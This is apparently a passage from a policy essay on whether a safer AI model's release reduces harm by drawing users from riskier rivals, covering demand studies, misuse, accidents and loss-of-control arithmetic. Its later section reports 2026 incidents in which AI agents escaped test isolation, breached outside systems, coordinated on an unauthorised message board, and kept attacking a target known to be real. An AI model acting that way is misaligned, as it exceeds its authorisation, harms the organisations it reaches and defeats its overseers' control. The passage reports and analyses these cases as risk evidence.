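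*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on how likely this is. It examines prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Models whose developers keep the weights private mostly stayed at their launch price, with changes in only 1.8 percent of weekly observations, or 0.9 percent when weighted by use. For open-weight models, which many companies can compete to host, the figures were 5.5 and 10.5 percent.

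Demirer and colleagues also estimated how buyers respond to price. When a company hosting an open-weight model cut its price by 1 percent, its sales rose by about 1.1 percent. They expect the whole market to respond much less, because much of a host's gain comes from other hosts and other models. A price cut in this market would therefore mostly shift existing use between hosts and models, at least in the short run. They could not make the same estimate for closed models, because those prices hardly vary.

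Comparing different models gives weaker evidence. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) on OpenRouter, found almost no correlation between a model's price and its use. Users may still care about price, because expensive models are often better and their quality can offset their higher price.

A user may also keep both models and use more AI in total. Someone who had 100 sessions a month with the rival's model might now have 80 with it and 60 with the new one. Only 20 of those 60 sessions replaced use of the rival's model, so this person's diversion share is one third, below the 0.5 needed in the example. A sales department might still count this person as a customer won from the rival.

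### What happened to demand after earlier releases

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) was an early attempt to find out whether new models replace existing ones. Fradkin, an economist at Boston University, collected daily usage figures for 249 models on OpenRouter from January 11 to April 11, 2025. He compared the use of likely competitors before and after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three gained users quickly, but their use levelled off or grew more slowly within a few weeks. He saw a clear fall in an existing model's use in only one case, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

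The study by Demirer and colleagues, which Fradkin co-wrote, replaced this preliminary analysis in December 2025. It covers more releases and adds records of business customers on Microsoft's Azure cloud. For each release on OpenRouter, they plotted the use of the new model and the five most popular existing models over the 20 or so days before and after the launch.

| Release | Data | Use of existing models |
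|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OpenRouter | Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost one for one; little effect on rivals |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | OpenRouter | Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell by about as much as the new model gained |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | OpenRouter | No clear replacement; total use grew along with the new model's |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | OpenRouter | Little or no visible replacement |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenRouter | Growth of DeepSeek Chat V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet levelled off; no sudden change at launch |
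| Grok Code Fast 1 | OpenRouter | No change in the trends of other leading models |
| GPT-4o | Azure | Steep fall in the share of firms using the two most popular earlier models |

The GPT-4o result is weaker evidence of substitution than it looks, because OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure at the time. The firms were almost certainly moving from OpenAI's older models to its newer one, much as Anthropic's customers did.

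These results weaken the release claim because, in the cases where the new model most clearly replaced something, it replaced an older model from the same company. Comparing the new model with rivals' models therefore reveals little about its effect on harm. The developer needs to compare it with its predecessor, which the company would have kept selling if it hadn't released the new one.

The break-even rule can account for this with another term. If s is the share of use that comes from the developer's own older model and r_O is that model's harm per use, the change in harm is U(r_N − d·r_R − s·r_O). Suppose in the invented example 70 million sessions come from the older model, 10 million from rivals and 20 million from market expansion. If the older model caused 3 harmful events per million sessions, the release would prevent 50 events on balance. If it caused only 1 per million, perhaps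 because it was less capable, the release would add 90 events, even though the rivals' models are equally risky in both cases.

### Whether these studies measure the effect of a release

Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they lack the ideal experiment, which would give a new model to some users at random and withhold it from others. Comparing use before and after a launch requires assuming that nothing else important happened at the same time. Fradkin gives the example of a large app joining OpenRouter in the same week, which would look like market expansion. He also has to assume that the release did not draw people to OpenRouter from elsewhere. A programmer who switched from buying directly from OpenAI to using Gemini through OpenRouter would be substituting one model for another, but would appear in OpenRouter's records only as a new customer.

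Rapid growth makes substitution harder to see. Between January and April 2025, use of OpenRouter rose from about 50 billion tokens a day to more than 250 billion, or about 43 percent every 20 days if growth was steady. A rival whose use stayed level for 20 days after a launch would end that period with about 30 percent less use than if it had grown at the average rate. The new model might have taken that missing use, even though a chart of the rival's use would show no fall.

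Gemini 2.5 Pro may be an example of gradual switching. In April, when the only version that had been available for long was a free one with tight limits, Fradkin interpreted the model's adoption as evidence of market expansion. Using data from after the full release, Demirer and colleagues found that the model gained market share as use of DeepSeek Chat V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet levelled off. They did not treat this as proof of substitution because use of neither rival changed abruptly at the launch, but gradual switching would produce this pattern.

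If a release brings in a lot of new use, total use should rise above its previous trend. Demirer and colleagues found no unusual rise after the major releases they marked, except Grok Code Fast 1. The other successful releases may have taken up growth that would otherwise have gone to other models, which counts as substitution here, or they may have expanded the market too little to stand out.

The case for market expansion is strongest for Grok Code Fast 1, xAI's fast, cheap programming model. It won a large share of the market within a week, while Claude 4 Sonnet and the other leading models continued on their earlier trends. But xAI had subsidised the launch, and the model was free on Roo Code, a popular programming app. People may use a free product for work they would not pay for, so the result may not apply to a release at an ordinary price.

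Fradkin presented this work at a workshop held by MIT FutureTech, a research group. The workshop summary, *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, concludes that demand for new models "rarely comes from cross-creator substitution". That fairly describes the charts for the first few weeks after a launch on OpenRouter. The evidence doesn't support it as a general claim about where demand comes from, because the charts don't show how fast rivals would have grown without the release.

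The participants were also surprised that older models often kept their users, even though switching is easy on the platform. They suggested that users might stay because testing a new model is expensive, because customers have built their software around a particular model, or because the models suit different purposes. In the first two cases, use might still move to the new model after the 20 days that the charts cover. If the models suit different purposes, much of it might never move.

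Model use seems to change a lot over longer periods. The ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60 percent of use, and none of them had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in the year. Some of this must have been substitution between rivals, but we can't tell how much from shares alone. If a company serves 50 million of 100 million sessions and a newcomer adds another 50 million, the company's share falls from 50 to 33 percent even though it loses no sessions.

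The customers in these studies are also unusual. OpenRouter serves mainly app developers, many of them at start-ups. Programming accounts for nearly half of recent use, and role-play and technology account for about 15 percent each. Azure's customers probably include more established firms. Neither dataset covers people who use ChatGPT or Claude through the companies' own apps. Neither identifies people with dangerous intentions, whose diversion share could be very different from the average.

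Tokens are also an imperfect measure, because a diversion share measured in tokens mostly reflects the heaviest users. A programming assistant that rereads a large codebase can use more tokens in an afternoon than a person asking for dangerous advice would use in a year.

### How many models people use

If most people use only one chatbot, a new model has to get users to switch from a rival or attract people who use none. If most people use several, a new model can take some of their existing use or add to it. Published estimates of how many people use several (called multihoming) range from a small minority to a large majority, mainly because they count different things.

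Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed chatbot users in late 2025 for *Beyond Benchmarks*. Of 170 active users who gave complete answers, 82.4 percent had used at least two chatbots in the previous six months. But the researchers recruited mainly through technology communities on Reddit and professional networks, and most respondents used AI daily.

Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 44 percent of US adults said they had ever used ChatGPT, 24 percent Gemini, 17 percent Copilot and 14 percent Meta AI. The percentages for all chatbots, including smaller ones, add up to 116. Only about half of adults had used any chatbot, so the average user had tried more than two.

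Regular use of several chatbots is much less common. Apptopia, a company that analyses mobile apps, counted only apps that a person opened at least five times in a month (*GenAI Chatbots*, 2026). By that standard, 86 percent of US users used one chatbot app in the second quarter of 2026, 11 percent used two and 3 percent used three or more. The count excludes use through websites, which is an important gap for people who work at a computer.

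Businesses fall somewhere between these estimates. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms on Azure using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to about 50 percent in mid-2025. Most of those firms still did over 90 percent of their work with a single model, which suggests that they were trying out the others. Fradkin found that popular programming apps used a mix of models, but each user of an app may still have a single favourite.

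Apptopia also compared people's daily time in one chatbot app during the 30 days before and after they downloaded a second. Time in the first app rose for Claude users who downloaded ChatGPT and for Grok users who downloaded either ChatGPT or Claude. It fell only for ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude, by 13.5 percent.

If Apptopia's average of 24.9 minutes a day in ChatGPT refers to the period after these users downloaded Claude, their time in ChatGPT fell by about 4 minutes a day, while they spent 26.1 minutes a day in Claude. Only about 15 percent of their time in Claude would then have replaced time in ChatGPT, and the change would reduce harm only if Claude caused less than about 15 percent as much harm per minute as ChatGPT.

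This estimate is very rough and probably too low. Apptopia averaged only over people who opened the app on a given day, so people who stopped using ChatGPT entirely didn't lower the average. The comparison also lacks a control group. People often download a second chatbot when they have more work for chatbots to do, and their use of the first might have grown even faster if the second had not been available.

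Awan and colleagues asked respondents about switching. Fourteen had made Claude their main tool after using another, and 11 of them came from ChatGPT. Twenty-one had switched to Gemini in the same way, 18 of them from ChatGPT. In the same sample, 59 people had used Claude in the previous six months. People do switch between rivals, but these figures can't be diversion shares because they exclude everyone who started with the new product or added it without giving up the old one.

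### Why user growth does not settle the question

Many more people now use AI. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in March 2025. OpenAI reported 900 million in February 2026, according to The American Bazaar, and by September 2026 there were about 1.2 billion. Anthropic's revenue also multiplied over this period, so Anthropic grew without ChatGPT shrinking.

Other counts also show that the market was expanding. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) puts the share of adults using them in 2024 at a third, although Pew asked a slightly different question that year. EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT’s shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* cites the analytics firm Similarweb in reporting that average monthly visits to generative AI sites rose 70 percent in a year, to 9.5 billion.

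ChatGPT's weekly users nearly doubled between March 2025 and February 2026, although newspapers often describe it as losing ground in this period. Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent about a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7 to 25.2 percent. That fall doesn't measure how many customers left ChatGPT, though Gemini may have attracted people who would otherwise have chosen it.

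Growth in total use doesn't show that most use of a new model is market expansion, either. Suppose that rivals serve 500 million sessions a month both before and after a release, and that the new model serves 100 million, so total use rises by 100 million. The diversion share is zero if the rivals would have stayed at 500 million without the release, but 0.8 if they would have grown to 580 million. The published figures are the same in both cases, but at the harm rates in the earlier example, the release adds 200 harmful events in the first case and prevents 120 in the second.

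Annual totals also combine the effects of many releases with those of advertising, lower prices, new features and word of mouth. Even a perfect estimate of how much new models expanded the market would be an average across releases, and the OpenRouter results suggest that individual releases differ widely.

The diversion share may rise as the market matures, because as fewer people remain who have never used a chatbot, more of a new model's users have to come from its rivals. Apptopia reported in July 2026 that growth in the use of chatbot apps had slowed for five months in a row, and that ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 1.7 percent in June. But existing users can still find new uses for AI, so the market may keep expanding even if growth in users slows.

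### How a developer could measure it

Businesses sometimes ask departing customers where they are going or new customers where they came from, and Oxera notes that the answers may make it possible to estimate diversion. The U.S. Department of Justice considers customer surveys alongside other evidence when it assesses competition between merging firms. Asking a new AI model's users what they used before is not enough, because they may still be using the earlier product just as much. It is better to ask what they would do if the new model disappeared. Awan and colleagues asked a similar question in their survey, namely whether users would keep their plan, downgrade, switch to a competitor or stop using AI if the price rose by 25 percent.

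People are not always good at predicting their own behaviour, so an experiment would be more convincing. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) shows that one is practical. The researchers recruited 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and randomly assigned them to abstain for either two weeks or one day. Because participants had to give up all AI, the experiment could not measure switching. Asking people to give up only one company's model, and recording their use of the others, would come close to measuring the diversion share. This would still miss people so dependent on the model that they refuse the payment, and two weeks may be too short for a firm to rebuild its software around a replacement.

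Browsing records could also show whether households that gain access to a new model spend less time with a competitor's. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) used such records to study search engines rather than rival models, after OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search feature to people who used the chatbot without signing in. It compared 945 households that had used ChatGPT this way with 429 that used Gemini and had never used ChatGPT. ChatGPT use rose in the first group relative to the second, with no detectable fall in the use of conventional search engines. The comparison group makes this design stronger than a simple before-and-after chart, but the study could have missed a small fall.

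A developer could get even better evidence by offering a new model to a randomly chosen half of a waiting list and asking everyone on the list for permission to track their use of other chatbots. The other half would get the model a few weeks later. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explicitly requires such a measurement before it relies on a comparison with rivals. Anthropic's Risk Reports must address four subjects, which include competitors' capabilities and safeguards but not what Anthropic's own users would have done without the new model.

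## Why the answer differs for misuse, accidents and loss of control

The fourth premise of the release claim is that harm falls when use moves from a riskier model to a safer one. Whether this is true depends on the kind of harm. Even when measured well, the diversion share describes the average user, who has little to do with some of the gravest harms. Accidents, meaning harm from a model's errors or behaviour in ordinary use, grow with the number of people exposed. Misuse, meaning harm that a user intends, depends mostly on the weakest safeguards that a malicious person can find. Loss of control, in which an AI system causes harm while acting outside human control, may depend more on how many developers build powerful systems than on which developers customers choose.

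### Accidents grow with the number of people exposed

The claim that a release replaces riskier use is strongest for accidents. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with chest pain or a mental health crisis doesn't want a harmful answer and has no reason to avoid a model that gives fewer of them. Suppose a rival's model gives dangerous advice in 30 of every million health conversations and the new model does so in 10. If 5 million conversations a month move to the new model, the number that include dangerous advice falls from 150 to 50, even if none of the users knows that one model is safer.

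Williams and colleagues rely on the same relationship when they warn companies against weakening their safeguards to match a rival's. More people would be using a risky model, so bad health advice, help with suicide attempts and "AI psychosis" (delusions that emerge or worsen during conversations with a chatbot) could become more common. By the same reasoning, moving people away from such a model should reduce harm.

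The developer has to compare safeguards that address the harm in question, though. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens does not help a suicidal teenager, and a model that gives the same refusal whenever someone mentions suicide may leave a person in crisis without help.

Some of the people most at risk may be the least likely to switch. A person with growing delusions may stay with the rival's model because it agrees with them. Estimates based on the rival's average accident rate would then overstate the benefit of switching. The time people spend talking to a model may also matter more than the number of users. If a new model causes half as much psychological harm per hour but people talk to it for twice as long, the total harm stays the same.

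Market expansion is harder to judge here than the break-even rule suggests, because the rule assumes that people who would otherwise have used no AI would have come to no harm. Without a chatbot, a person with a worrying symptom might call a doctor, read something worse on a website or do nothing. A million new conversations might produce 10 pieces of dangerous advice but persuade 15 people to seek treatment for equally serious illnesses. The new use probably does more good than harm if those 15 would otherwise have ignored their illnesses, but more harm than good if most of them would have called a doctor anyway. A developer therefore needs to know what its new users would have done about their health, as well as which chatbot they would have used.

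Williams and colleagues add that structural risks, which arise from the way AI reshapes institutions and incentives, might also grow as companies deploy more risky models. Switching from a rival's model may reduce these risks less than it reduces others. For example, if students stop learning to write because chatbots write for them, it makes little difference which company's chatbot they use.

### Malicious users have little reason to switch

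A person who wants help with a cyberattack and already has a model that provides it has no reason to switch to one that will probably refuse and may close their account. The people who switch are therefore not a random sample of those who could, which economists call selection. A new model might take many of a rival's ordinary users and almost none of its malicious ones. Its overall diversion share would be high, but the rival's model would still help nearly everyone who had misused it before.

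Suppose 100 people would ask a rival's model for help with a serious crime, and 50 of them would get it. The new model would help only 5 in 100. If ten of the 100 try the new model first and those it refuses give up, the expected number who get help falls from 50 to 45.5. If those it refuses go to the rival's model, the number rises to 50.25, because those ten people have two models to try.

The safer release therefore removes little misuse, so a developer can defend the claim that it adds little risk but not that it lowers risk. The weaker claim is plausible when malicious people already have something about as useful. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that OpenAI described the cyber capabilities of some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as only a few months behind the frontier. People who run such a model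 on their own computers also avoid a company's monitoring. But a new frontier model could still help with misuse that open-weight models can't yet support, unless a rival's model already does.

Some malicious users would switch to the new model because they don't expect it to refuse. OpenAI found in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that a meaningful share of threat activity falls into a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on context, such as translating a text or creating a website. A fraudster with a letter to translate can choose the model that translates best. If the new model's filters let the request through, the switch prevents no harm, and a better translation might deceive more people. In these cases the new model is safer only if its developer is better at spotting suspicious accounts over time.

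### The conditions for "adds little"

Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold for misuse to stay the same if a company lowered its safeguards to match those of an equally capable rival model. They don't present the list as complete. A well-guarded release can more easily avoid adding to misuse, because only the misuse that gets past its safeguards can add to the total. The same conditions still apply to that remaining misuse.

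Malicious people first have to know about the rival's risky model. Williams and colleagues question whether they do, since information about a model's dangerous capabilities may not be public and a malicious person may choose a famous model over a riskier one they have never heard of. Such a person could discover what AI can do for them through a well-known company's release. Their ignorance can also be a reason in favour of the release, because someone who tries the new model because everybody uses it, and gets a refusal, may conclude that no model will help.

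Switching to the rival's model also has to be easy. Otherwise, the rival's model is no real alternative, and any help the new model gives is additional. Williams and colleagues think switching is probably easy in most cases, but they rate this condition questionable too. Some models need a lot of computing power or are difficult to connect to other software, and moving from a closed model to an open-weight one may be especially hard. So even if an open-weight model's test scores match the new model's, it might be a fair baseline for a skilled group but not for an amateur.

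Williams and colleagues doubt the condition that malicious people gain nothing from using two risky models together. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that people can do harm with a combination of models even when each model is safe on its own. Regulators have also begun to address combined use. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how the European Union's framework for the most capable general-purpose models encourages developers to consider how malicious people might use a model alongside other AI agents. This change in what regulators expect of developers isn't evidence of how much a second frontier model adds to what people can do with the first.

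If the two models complement each other, the new model could add to misuse because the rival's model is also available. A developer can't rule this out by comparing what each model can do on its own.

Recent attempts to quantify misuse give some idea of what a developer would have to show. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents tentative models of nine attack scenarios. In seven of them, the best AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk. All four factors in the models (the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the probability of success and the damage per attack) contributed to the increase, and no single factor was the key one across scenarios.

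A release therefore adds little risk only if its combined effect on all four factors is small. If expected harm is the product of these factors, a release that raises each by 5 percent would raise expected harm by about 22 percent. A developer that shows its model doesn't make individual attacks more likely to succeed has addressed only one factor, and the release could still attract more attackers.

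*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends basing danger thresholds for misuse on expected harm, using explicit risk models that account for how a developer releases its system. It separates the harm that would occur without AI from the additional harm that AI makes possible. A developer could test the more modest claim in a similar way by including the rival's current model in the baseline, but it would need good estimates of how malicious people choose between models.

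A small increase in the risk of misuse can cancel out a large improvement in everyday safety. Suppose a release prevents 20 deaths a year from bad health advice but raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 5,000 people by 0.4 percentage points. The added risk of attack amounts to 20 expected deaths a year, which offsets the lives saved, but the developer could at best measure only the drop in deaths from bad advice.

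### Each developer may add a separate chance of losing control

A powerful AI system could escape its developer's control even without a malicious customer. Williams and colleagues give the example of a risky model with a 1 percent chance of a loss-of-control event and point out that a second such model could double the probability. If the two chances are independent, the probability of at least one event is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 percent.

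A safer second model adds less risk, but it still adds some. If the first model had a 1 percent chance of failure and the second had a 0.1 percent chance, the total would be about 1.1 percent. To lower the total below 1 percent, the second developer would have to make the first model less likely to fail, and taking some of its customers may not do that.

The total could also be higher than the sum of the separate chances. Williams and colleagues worry that several escaped models might amplify each other's harmful behaviour, or exchange code and strategies and become harder to control.

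This arithmetic applies most directly to a decision to build a powerful system. Selling a finished model can make a failure more likely, because many more copies run with access to customers' computers. But it can also reduce the risk of failures during customers' use if those customers would otherwise have given the same access to a less reliable model.

### When the first developer to arrive settles the outcome

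A safety-minded company might say it is entering the field mainly because a careful developer could get there first and prevent a careless one from causing a disaster. Adding up separate chances of disaster leaves out this possibility, but an example from an online discussion of marginal risk includes it.

Suppose each developer has an independent 80 percent chance of building an AI system powerful enough to decide humanity's future, and a 10 percent chance of having aligned it by then, so that it acts as people intend. Each developer is equally likely to be first. The first system settles the outcome, preventing later disasters if it is aligned and causing a disaster if it is not.

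With one developer, the chance of disaster is 72 percent. With two, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.2², or 96 percent, and nine in ten of those cases end in disaster, so the chance of disaster is 86.4 percent. With three, the chance that at least one arrives is 99.2 percent, and the chance of disaster is 89.28 percent. The third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points, even though it is as dangerous as the other two, because most of the disasters it might cause would have happened without it.

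Now suppose the third developer is more careful and has a 30 percent chance of alignment. It arrives first in a third of the cases in which anyone arrives, so the chance of disaster is:

0.992 × (2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.827

A safer developer can reduce the risk of disaster by joining, even if its own system is more likely than not to cause one. Here, its entry lowers the chance of disaster from 86.4 to about 82.7 percent.

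But the newcomer has to be considerably safer than its rivals to reduce the risk. Its entry leaves the chance of disaster unchanged if its own chance of alignment is about 18.7 percent, nearly twice theirs. With a 15 percent chance, it would still be safer than either rival, but its entry would raise the chance of disaster to 87.6 percent.

The newcomer arrives first in about 33.1 percent of all cases. In 29.9 percent of all cases, it replaces a rival that would otherwise have arrived. In the other 3.2 percent, nobody else would have built such a system, so the newcomer's entry creates a new danger. The break-even rule for use also applies here, with first arrivals in place of sessions and a diversion share of about 90 percent.

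The result depends heavily on how likely the rivals are to succeed at alignment. The table holds that chance at 10 percent and varies the chance that each developer, including the newcomer, builds the decisive system.

| Each developer's chance of building the system | Disaster with two developers | Disaster with a third that is no safer | Chance of alignment the third needs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
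| 80% | 86.4% | 89.3% | 18.7% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 78.8% | 48.6% |
| 20% | 32.4% | 43.9% | 80.8% |

A modest advantage in safety is enough to justify a newcomer joining if somebody else will almost certainly build the system anyway, but if the rivals will probably fail, the newcomer needs to be very confident in its own system. Two people who agree on how safe a company is can therefore disagree about whether it should exist if they expect different outcomes without it.

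The effect also depends on speed. If the careful developer with a 30 percent chance of alignment always beat its rivals when it succeeded, its entry would lower the chance of disaster to about 73 percent. If it always came last, its entry would raise the chance to 88.6 percent, because it would matter only if both rivals had failed. The benefit comes from getting ahead, but the release claim depends on the new model being no more capable than a rival's. A company that uses both arguments has to explain how it will stay level with its rivals in dangerous capabilities and still beat them when it succeeds at alignment.

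The example also assumes that an aligned system would stop every later misaligned one. If it couldn't, avoiding disaster would require every system to be aligned. The chance of disaster would then be about 92.2 percent with two developers and 96.6 percent after the careful third one joined. Even a newcomer that was certain to align its system would leave the risk unchanged.

These numbers are all invented, and they are about joining the field. Selling a comparable model affects this contest only if it changes who is likely to arrive first, how soon, or how careful they are.

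### Shared technology makes failures less independent

AI companies use similar methods, so their models may fail for the same reasons. If two models each have a 1 percent chance of failure and would fail in exactly the same circumstances, the chance of at least one failure stays at 1 percent. If half of each model's risk comes from a shared cause, that chance rises to about 1.5 percent, compared with 1.99 percent if the failures were independent. By this calculation, an additional developer adds less risk when failures are correlated, provided that two failures at once are no worse than one.

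In the contest between developers, a newcomer's effect on the risk depends on whether the developers' chances of success are linked. Suppose that building the decisive system depends on one scientific question, so that either all the developers succeed or none does. Adding a newcomer then doesn't make it more likely that such a system is built. The chance of disaster is 72 percent with two equally dangerous developers and stays at 72 percent with three. A newcomer with more than a 10 percent chance of alignment lowers the risk, and one with a 30 percent chance would lower it to about 67 percent.

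The newcomer's case is weaker if it trains and checks its system in much the same way as its rivals. Its system would then probably be misaligned whenever theirs would be, so its chance of alignment couldn't be far above their 10 percent. To justify the 30 percent figure, it would need something they lack, such as a better method or a greater willingness to stop when a test goes badly. Shared methods don't otherwise change the calculation, because only the first system's alignment counts.

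Companies had published little evidence of such an advantage by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) concluded that companies' measures against loss of control "remain vastly underdeveloped", and that companies typically described open research directions instead. A company with only research directions to describe may still be more careful than its rivals, but it would struggle to show that it had cleared a threshold like 18.7 percent.

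### Unreleased models have already reached outside systems

Several incidents in 2026 show that some of the risk arises before a model has any customers. The Hugging Face breach happened in July, after OpenAI models got around the controls meant to isolate them during cybersecurity tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main driver was a research model the company never intended to release. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

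Agents running a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. This gives some early support to the worry that misaligned models could reinforce each other, although both models came from the same company.

Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company, had left them connected. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

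That distinction is reasonable, since the models had instructions to attack a target and mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. OpenAI's agents had to break out of their isolation, which makes the Hugging Face incident better evidence about loss of control. But faulty equipment doesn't fully explain Anthropic's case, because one of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, continued its attack after recognising that the target was real.

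Both companies ran these tests with weaker safeguards than their customers get, to measure what the models could do. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour. That is reassuring about its products, but comparing two companies' products can miss a large difference in how safely they test, because a developer with excellent filters could still have a poorly isolated test environment.

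Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Google and Meta also traced incidents to misconfigured test environments, and that Meta, like Anthropic, had been working with Irregular. Anthropic and Meta build their models separately and compete for customers, yet environments from the same supplier exposed outside organisations to both companies' models. Anyone who treated the two companies' chances of failure as independent would have underestimated the chance of both failing in the same year.

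By early October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Later that month it resumed training its most advanced models after a pause, but without internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* says the restriction was meant to reduce the risk of unreleased models taking unapproved actions online during training. None of the incidents was a catastrophe, but a more capable model could do more damage in the same way.

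A release can't offset this risk by attracting a rival's customers. Winning a tenth of them might prevent many pieces of bad health advice, but both companies would still train and test their next models. The shift in customers could change this risk only indirectly, by changing how much money each company has to spend on its next model and on containing it.

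## How a release can bring in money and speed up AI development

Revenue from a model helps fund its successor, so even a release that replaces riskier use could speed up AI development. To defend the fifth premise, a developer needs some idea of how much sooner the next generation of models will arrive because of the release.

### What development would look like without the release

A developer can use a finished model to build the next one without releasing it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal Anthropic model that appears to be more powerful than the company's Mythos models. Anthropic doesn't plan to release it, but isn't slowing development broadly. The blogger thezvi suggests in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 might be highly specialised for internal tasks, too dangerous to sell, or likely to speed up other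 developers if they had access.

OpenAI's researchers also seem to have benefited from a model before its release. Simon Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart of the median researcher's daily spending on AI, which rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and $600 by late August. He guesses that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the model would have helped OpenAI's research even if no customer had ever used it.

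A company would use the model internally even without releasing it, so the release can speed up development only through what customers pay, what investors conclude from its success, and what customers build with it.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic accepts that its models may speed up other developers. The models are evidence that AI is commercially viable, which attracts investment, and Anthropic's demand for computing power encourages suppliers to provide more of it. Anthropic calls such effects "inherently difficult to quantify or analyze" and treats them as a caveat to its conclusion that the risks from its models are low.

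### Income that pays for chips and staff

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a feedback loop in which a better model earns a company more money, which it spends on chips and data to improve its next model. They consider it self-evident that this already happens at individual companies. If progress continues to depend on ever more computing power, they expect that even minor obstacles to deployment would slow the growth of revenue and computing power.

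The figures Cunningham and colleagues collect fit this account. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, with some outliers such as Anthropic. Staff numbers at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. But these figures show only that revenue, staff and chips grew together. Investors who expected better models could have paid for the staff and chips in advance, and Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment pays for most of the companies' spending.

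A new model's sales also overstate how much money its release adds. Suppose a model earns $1 billion in a year, of which $700 million comes from customers who would otherwise have paid for the developer's older model, $100 million from rivals' customers and $200 million from new customers. The developer has $300 million more than it would have had without the release, but the industry has only $200 million more. New customers add both use and money. Customers who switch from a rival bring the industry no additional money, so a high diversion share also limits how much a release speeds up AI development.

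Even the additional money doesn't all go into a more capable model. The developer needs chips to serve its new customers, and those chips can't run experiments at the same time. Experiments also use most of the computing power that companies devote to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs. And if the developer is behind the leading company, the money may help it catch up without making the next dangerous capability arrive any sooner.

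Developers reply that some of the income pays for safety work and gives them influence. Anthropic's Risk Report argues that a company at the frontier can make safety practices cheap enough for others to adopt, study dangerous behaviour in advanced models, and advise governments with more credibility. The report's examples include Anthropic's filters against misuse, its published alignment research, and its support for SB 53, a California law on frontier AI.

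These examples show what Anthropic has done as a frontier company, not what one more release would allow it to do. If a release brought in $300 million and the company spent $30 million of it on safety, the reply would depend on what that $30 million achieved and how the other $270 million affected the pace of development. The company would have to publish how its safety spending changes with revenue and identify work it could not have paid for without the release. To claim credit for influence, it would also need evidence that governments or other companies acted differently because its product was on sale.

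### Investors and the supply of capital

Investors' expectations largely determine how much AI companies can spend, so a release could affect the pace of development most by changing those expectations. A successful product may make investors more willing to fund its developer, other AI companies, and the firms that make chips and build data centres. Cunningham and colleagues say they still need more data, including credible estimates of how a model's capabilities affect the cost of raising money.

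A comparable model probably gives investors less evidence of demand than the first model of its kind, because the rival's sales have already shown that people will pay. It could still convince investors that newcomers can catch up, which might encourage them to fund more companies. But it could also discourage them if they expect competition to lower prices and leave little profit.

Comparing investment before and after a launch would not show which of these happens. Investors often expect a release and put in money months earlier, so investment may change little at launch even if they would not have invested without the release. An unexpected delay would be more informative. If a company suddenly withheld a finished model for reasons unrelated to its finances, researchers could compare the terms on which it and its rivals raised money before and after the announcement. They would still have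 to separate the effect of the delay from investors' worries about whatever caused it.

Investment also does not always add computing power. Local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. When permits or electricity are scarce, more investment may raise the price of existing sites without putting many more chips into operation.

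A developer might reply that investors would otherwise give the money to a less careful rival. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, made a similar argument about leaving the field in a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. Karnofsky thinks many AI companies don't want to slow down and would welcome Anthropic's departure. He expects that even if everyone who shared his concerns stayed away from AI companies, the rest would "snap up all the investment and capital and a lot of the talent".

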